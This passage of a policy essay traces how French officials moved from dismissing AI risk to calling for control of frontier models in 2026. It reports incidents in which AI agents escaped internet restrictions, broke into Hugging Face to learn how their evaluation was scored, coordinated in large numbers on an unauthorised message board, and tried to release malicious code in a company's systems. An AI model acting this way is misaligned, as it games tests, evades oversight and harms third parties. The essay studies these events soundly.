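4. So those governments should demand a say in how the companies develop and test them.

This is a better argument than the import claim because its first premise is about how the models behave, which investigators can check. The companies' nationality matters mostly for inspection. The French government can pass a law and send inspectors to Mistral's offices in Paris, but to inspect an office in San Francisco it needs help from Washington or a credible threat to shut the company out of the European market.

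### Évian, June 2026

Macron hosted the G7 summit in Évian, and on 17 June Altman, Amodei and Hassabis joined the leaders for a working lunch on AI. Anthropic had withdrawn its best models on Washington's orders five days earlier, but people familiar with the talks said nobody mentioned this directly. The three executives talked mostly about cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, and war, and hardly at all about jobs or inequality. Amodei thought AI models would be better than people at everything within one or two years.

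Amodei, Hassabis and Altman disagreed about who should be in charge of AI. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies, led by the United States, to control access to the technology. Hassabis wanted an international standards body, also American-led and backed by the leading laboratories. Neither proposal is likely to have reassured a French president worried about American control of AI. Altman warned that AI's real risks could become an excuse for concentrating power in a few hands. LeCun had been saying much the same about Altman himself since 2023.

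At the end of the summit, Macron called for tighter international control of frontier models. There is little evidence of what he meant. The Monexus opinion piece *Macron's AI control pitch lands at a G7* (2026) relies on a video clip that stops in the middle of a remark about cybersecurity. Its writer thinks Macron was worried about hostile governments getting hold of the models rather than a model misbehaving. The summit produced no binding agreement.

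If that interpretation is right, Macron was still mostly concerned in June about who has the technology. The July incidents gave French ministers a reason to worry about the technology itself.

### The Security Council meeting

France used its September presidency of the United Nations Security Council to call a high-level meeting on AI and international security on the 23rd. Its four invited speakers were Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the French head of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

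Jean-Noël Barrot, now the foreign minister, chaired the UN Security Council meeting on AI. He said AI's capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. A government that took this literally would sometimes have to ask companies to slow down. Michael Kratsios, who spoke for the White House, said fast progress was no reason to pause.

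Amodei also told the Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, according to *« Pour le bien de l'humanité »*, an article on Developpez.com. In Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), both he and Bengio name loss of control as a major threat. Nineteen months earlier, Anne Bouverot had kept that subject off the agenda of the Paris summit and said there was no evidence for it.

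Altman rejected both blind optimism and "catastrophisme", according to *IA : les patrons d’Anthropic et OpenAI appellent à la vigilance* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story published by Lecourrier.vn. Unlike Altman, Amodei promised that his company, Anthropic, would slow down as much as necessary to make sure that each new model was safe. It was his first promise to slow down alone, ten days after he had called for a joint slowdown that hadn't happened.

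Bengio was the hardest on the companies. Laboratories often say they have to hurry because their competitors are hurrying, and he answered, "La course n'est pas une loi de la nature" (the race isn't a law of nature). He wanted independent evaluations, official authorisation for the most advanced systems and legal liability for their developers.

FrenchWeb's *À l'ONU, les patrons de l'IA prennent place à la table* (2026) reports these remarks and complains about the list of speakers. None of the four came from a European company that makes comparable models or from an EU institution, although the EU already has a law on such models. FrenchWeb concedes that the EU's absence was not irregular, since the Council is a meeting of states. But France chose the speakers and didn't invite Mistral. That choice makes more sense if French diplomats saw the meeting as a discussion of two American companies'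 accidents rather than a chance to promote French industry.

France was also absent from another appeal that week, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. On 21 September the leaders of more than 20 countries, including Canada, Germany and Australia, asked for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems and raised the possibility of an international regulator under the UN. French diplomats may have disliked something in the text, or they may have preferred their own initiative two days later, which would fit Pouget's view that France competes with its allies to set the agenda.

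### Barrot's reasons

Barrot was France's digital minister when the pause letter came out in 2023. He explained why France had called the Security Council meeting in an article for *Le Grand Continent* on 30 October 2026, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*. He wrote that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had caused very serious accidents that summer, even though both companies had promised to secure them better.

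The first accident lasted from 9 to 13 July. Barrot writes that OpenAI's models got around the protections meant to keep them off the internet and entered Hugging Face to steal the "corrigés", the answers to the exercise they were working on. In the second series of accidents, several versions of Anthropic's Claude, which also weren't supposed to have internet access, got into a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code.

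Barrot describes Hugging Face as Franco-American. The description is fair, since Hugging Face has French founders and its headquarters are in New York, and it lets a French minister present France as partly the victim of an American company's mistake. The word "accident", which people would also use for a leak at a chemical plant, puts the responsibility on the operator without suggesting that anyone intended harm.

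His main conclusion is that AI models can act outside the framework their designers intended, and that when they do they are "une menace bien réelle" (a very real threat). He had a much stronger basis for this than Bouverot did for dismissing the danger in February 2025, because by the time he wrote, the models had got into real companies' systems.

Barrot justifies the meeting by the threat to international peace and security, without appealing to human extinction. He doesn't use the phrase "loss of control" there either, but he describes half of what it means, which is AI systems acting outside what people intend. The incidents he cites are good evidence that this can happen. They are weaker evidence for the other half, that nobody could readily stop such systems, since the break-in at Hugging Face was over within five days.

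He adds that it would be naive to think governments know about every incident, and the second councillor reasons the same way about leaks. The suspicion is sensible, because companies have reasons to hide embarrassing failures. But it is hard to know how far to take it, because the number of unreported incidents is unknown. According to the AFP story on Lecourrier.vn, OpenAI and Anthropic reported the summer's incidents themselves, so the French case against them relies partly on their own honesty.

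### What the agents were after

Barrot is probably wrong about why OpenAI's agents broke in. The evaluator METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

This difference matters. A student who steals the answers to an exam gets a high mark on that exam, but one who breaks into the staff room to learn how the teachers mark can use that knowledge in every later exam, including one meant to test honesty. Similarly, if AI agents look for information about how people judge them, good results in a safety test become less reassuring, because the agents may behave well only when they expect to be assessed.

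METR also found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI thought it had isolated from each other, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. AFP reported only two AIs, but it may have been counting models, whereas METR counted running copies. Barrot's account of the break-in omits the message board, which makes the incident look more ordinary than it was. Hundreds of agents coordinating without their makers' permission would have supported his conclusion better than the theft he describes.

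### The Paris talks of November

On 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers, many of them by video. Afterwards he wrote on X that AI's rapid progress "poses real risks to our collective security", in the translation given by Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). He said that people had already seen this happen, and that the participants had made commitments on three priorities:

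- better independent and public evaluation of the risks of the most advanced models
- better sharing of alerts after a serious incident
- more responsibility for the people who develop the models

The official declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), is slightly less critical of the companies. Its signatories list three areas of consensus, starting with the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", which is what companies usually ask governments for. They also promise to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They describe those risks as inherently global and say no single state, company or international organisation can manage them all. Barrot's article presented the danger as foreign, whereas the signatories present it as shared, probably because Macron wanted American companies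 to sign.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts ten companies that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, and reports that they promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. Google didn't sign, although Hassabis had told the G7 leaders in June that AI was too important to leave to technologists. Meta and China didn't sign either. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks, but the United States stayed out of the declaration, as it had at the Paris summit.

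Only six countries signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Around sixty had signed the much vaguer statement of February 2025. Macron had little time to collect signatures, but governments may also be less willing to sign a text about the dangers of frontier models than one about innovation.

Mistral signed although Arthur Mensch had called extreme risks science fiction in February. He had also said in September that companies need systems to contain AI agents, and someone can support such safeguards without expecting AI to rebel. Mensch could therefore sign without changing his mind about extinction, and so could the other signatories.

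### How far French officials moved

French officials didn't have to retract anything to adopt this view, because the national AI commission and Bouverot had both dismissed the risk only for the AI that existed at the time, which didn't include the models of July 2026. Macron didn't mention the earlier position in his message after the Paris talks.

They also moved to a narrower risk than the one they had dismissed. Macron's "collective security" and Barrot's accidents involve AI systems breaking into computers, whereas the appeals of 2023 warned that AI might kill everybody. Someone who thinks the idea of extinction by AI is absurd can agree with every priority Macron listed. The commission had already asked for one part of the new policy, a French capacity to evaluate the most advanced models.

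But the change was fairly large. In early 2025 the French government treated runaway AI as a subject for novelists. By autumn 2026 its foreign minister was telling the Security Council's members that AI was advancing too dangerously to leave to the companies, and President Macron was asking those companies for a way to switch their models off. *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* (Loupia, 2026) reports that he also devoted an entire defence council to AI on 14 October. A defence council is a closed meeting of the president with senior ministers and military and intelligence chiefs.

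Loupia notes in the same article that French companies' cybersecurity duties depended on a law that the Assemblée nationale still hadn't debated in full session almost two years after the EU's deadline. A government that thinks AI models may break into companies has a good reason to pass a law requiring companies to protect themselves, and it can do so without Washington's agreement.

The order of events roughly fits the idea that concern about sovereignty made French officials pay attention to American models, and that the accidents then convinced them the models could be dangerous. Macron's call in Évian came five days after Washington's order to Anthropic, so dependence on America probably influenced what he said there, though France must have planned the lunch earlier. The Security Council meeting came two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, and Barrot gives the accidents as his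 reason for the meeting.

Other security problems may have contributed. France accused Iran of a cyberattack in October on the refrigeration systems of about 700 supermarkets and other shops, and Barrot called it the first large-scale cyber-sabotage in France. Open Magazine doesn't link the attack to AI, but a foreign minister dealing with spoiled food and burning freezers would naturally see AI break-ins as a national security issue.

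### Whether a European laboratory would make anyone safer

On 2 December, three weeks after the Paris talks, the French presidency announced a public-private initiative to advance European research in sovereign AI (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). France usually responds to dependence this way, but it is less obvious that such an initiative would reduce a hazard.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has four frontier laboratories, and that each has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one accident is

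1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%.

Now add a European laboratory that is twice as careful, with a 1% chance. The total becomes

1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.99 ≈ 8.7%,

so the world is slightly more dangerous than before, even though the newcomer is the safest laboratory in it. If the European laboratory takes so many customers that one of the others closes, the total is

1 − 0.98³ × 0.99 ≈ 6.8%,

and everyone is slightly safer. A European laboratory could also help in ways this calculation leaves out, for example by training people who know enough to inspect the American ones. But it reduces the danger only if it replaces riskier work or improves supervision. A politician who sees the hazard as American can easily miss this, because a French laboratory seems by definition not to be part of the problem.

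### Who welcomed the change

Bengio's research organisation supported the Paris declaration, but the French AI safety centre CeSIA said it was too weak. Stanciuc points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, so presumably each company can still decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. CeSIA had made a similar complaint after the New Delhi summit.

Pause IA called a march through Paris for 14 November to demand an international treaty. The route led from the American embassy to the Chinese one (Boero, 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*). The organisers thus also saw the danger as coming from abroad, but they blamed two countries for it and asked for much more than Macron did.

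Other French writers continued to describe existential risk as an idea imported from Silicon Valley. The NVO and Blast articles that present fear of extinction as a benefit to technology bosses appeared in October, after the Security Council meeting. In this view, the French government had given Altman and Amodei an extraordinary platform to announce how powerful their products were.

FrenchWeb also worried about who would write the rules. Amodei offered to let outside evaluators into Anthropic, with the kind of access a food inspector has. FrenchWeb asked who would appoint these evaluators, what information they would see and which authority could enforce their conclusions. Altman proposed common standards and said they mustn't strengthen the position of established companies, though he heads one himself.

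The idea that France conceded too much to the companies is partly true, but it applies better to the remedy than to the diagnosis. Barrot describes careless firms that probably hide some of their accidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic would be unlikely to describe themselves that way. The Paris declaration, however, is a set of promises that companies signed voluntarily, and companies generally prefer such promises to laws.

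French presidential politicians have mostly discussed AI in terms of dependence on the United States rather than existential risk. Soumillon (2026), in *G7 : l'IA au menu avant un diner Trump-Macron a Versailles*, quotes two former prime ministers on Washington's order to Anthropic. Gabriel Attal said that the AI war had already begun and called Anthropic the Americans' Strait of Hormuz, after the narrow passage for much of the world's oil. Édouard Philippe, who had announced in 2024 that he would run for president, warned that France controlled neither the models nor the computing power. Soumillon says they spoke at the G7 session on AI, but his article appeared before the session, so they probably made the remarks elsewhere.

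Attal's comparison of Anthropic to the Strait of Hormuz is about supply. Countries worry about the strait because someone might cut off the oil they want, so a politician who thinks of Anthropic in this way wants more access to its models. Barrot's argument implies that some of those models shouldn't be running until someone has checked them. Attal and Philippe spoke in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, so we can't tell from their remarks whether either would agree with Barrot.
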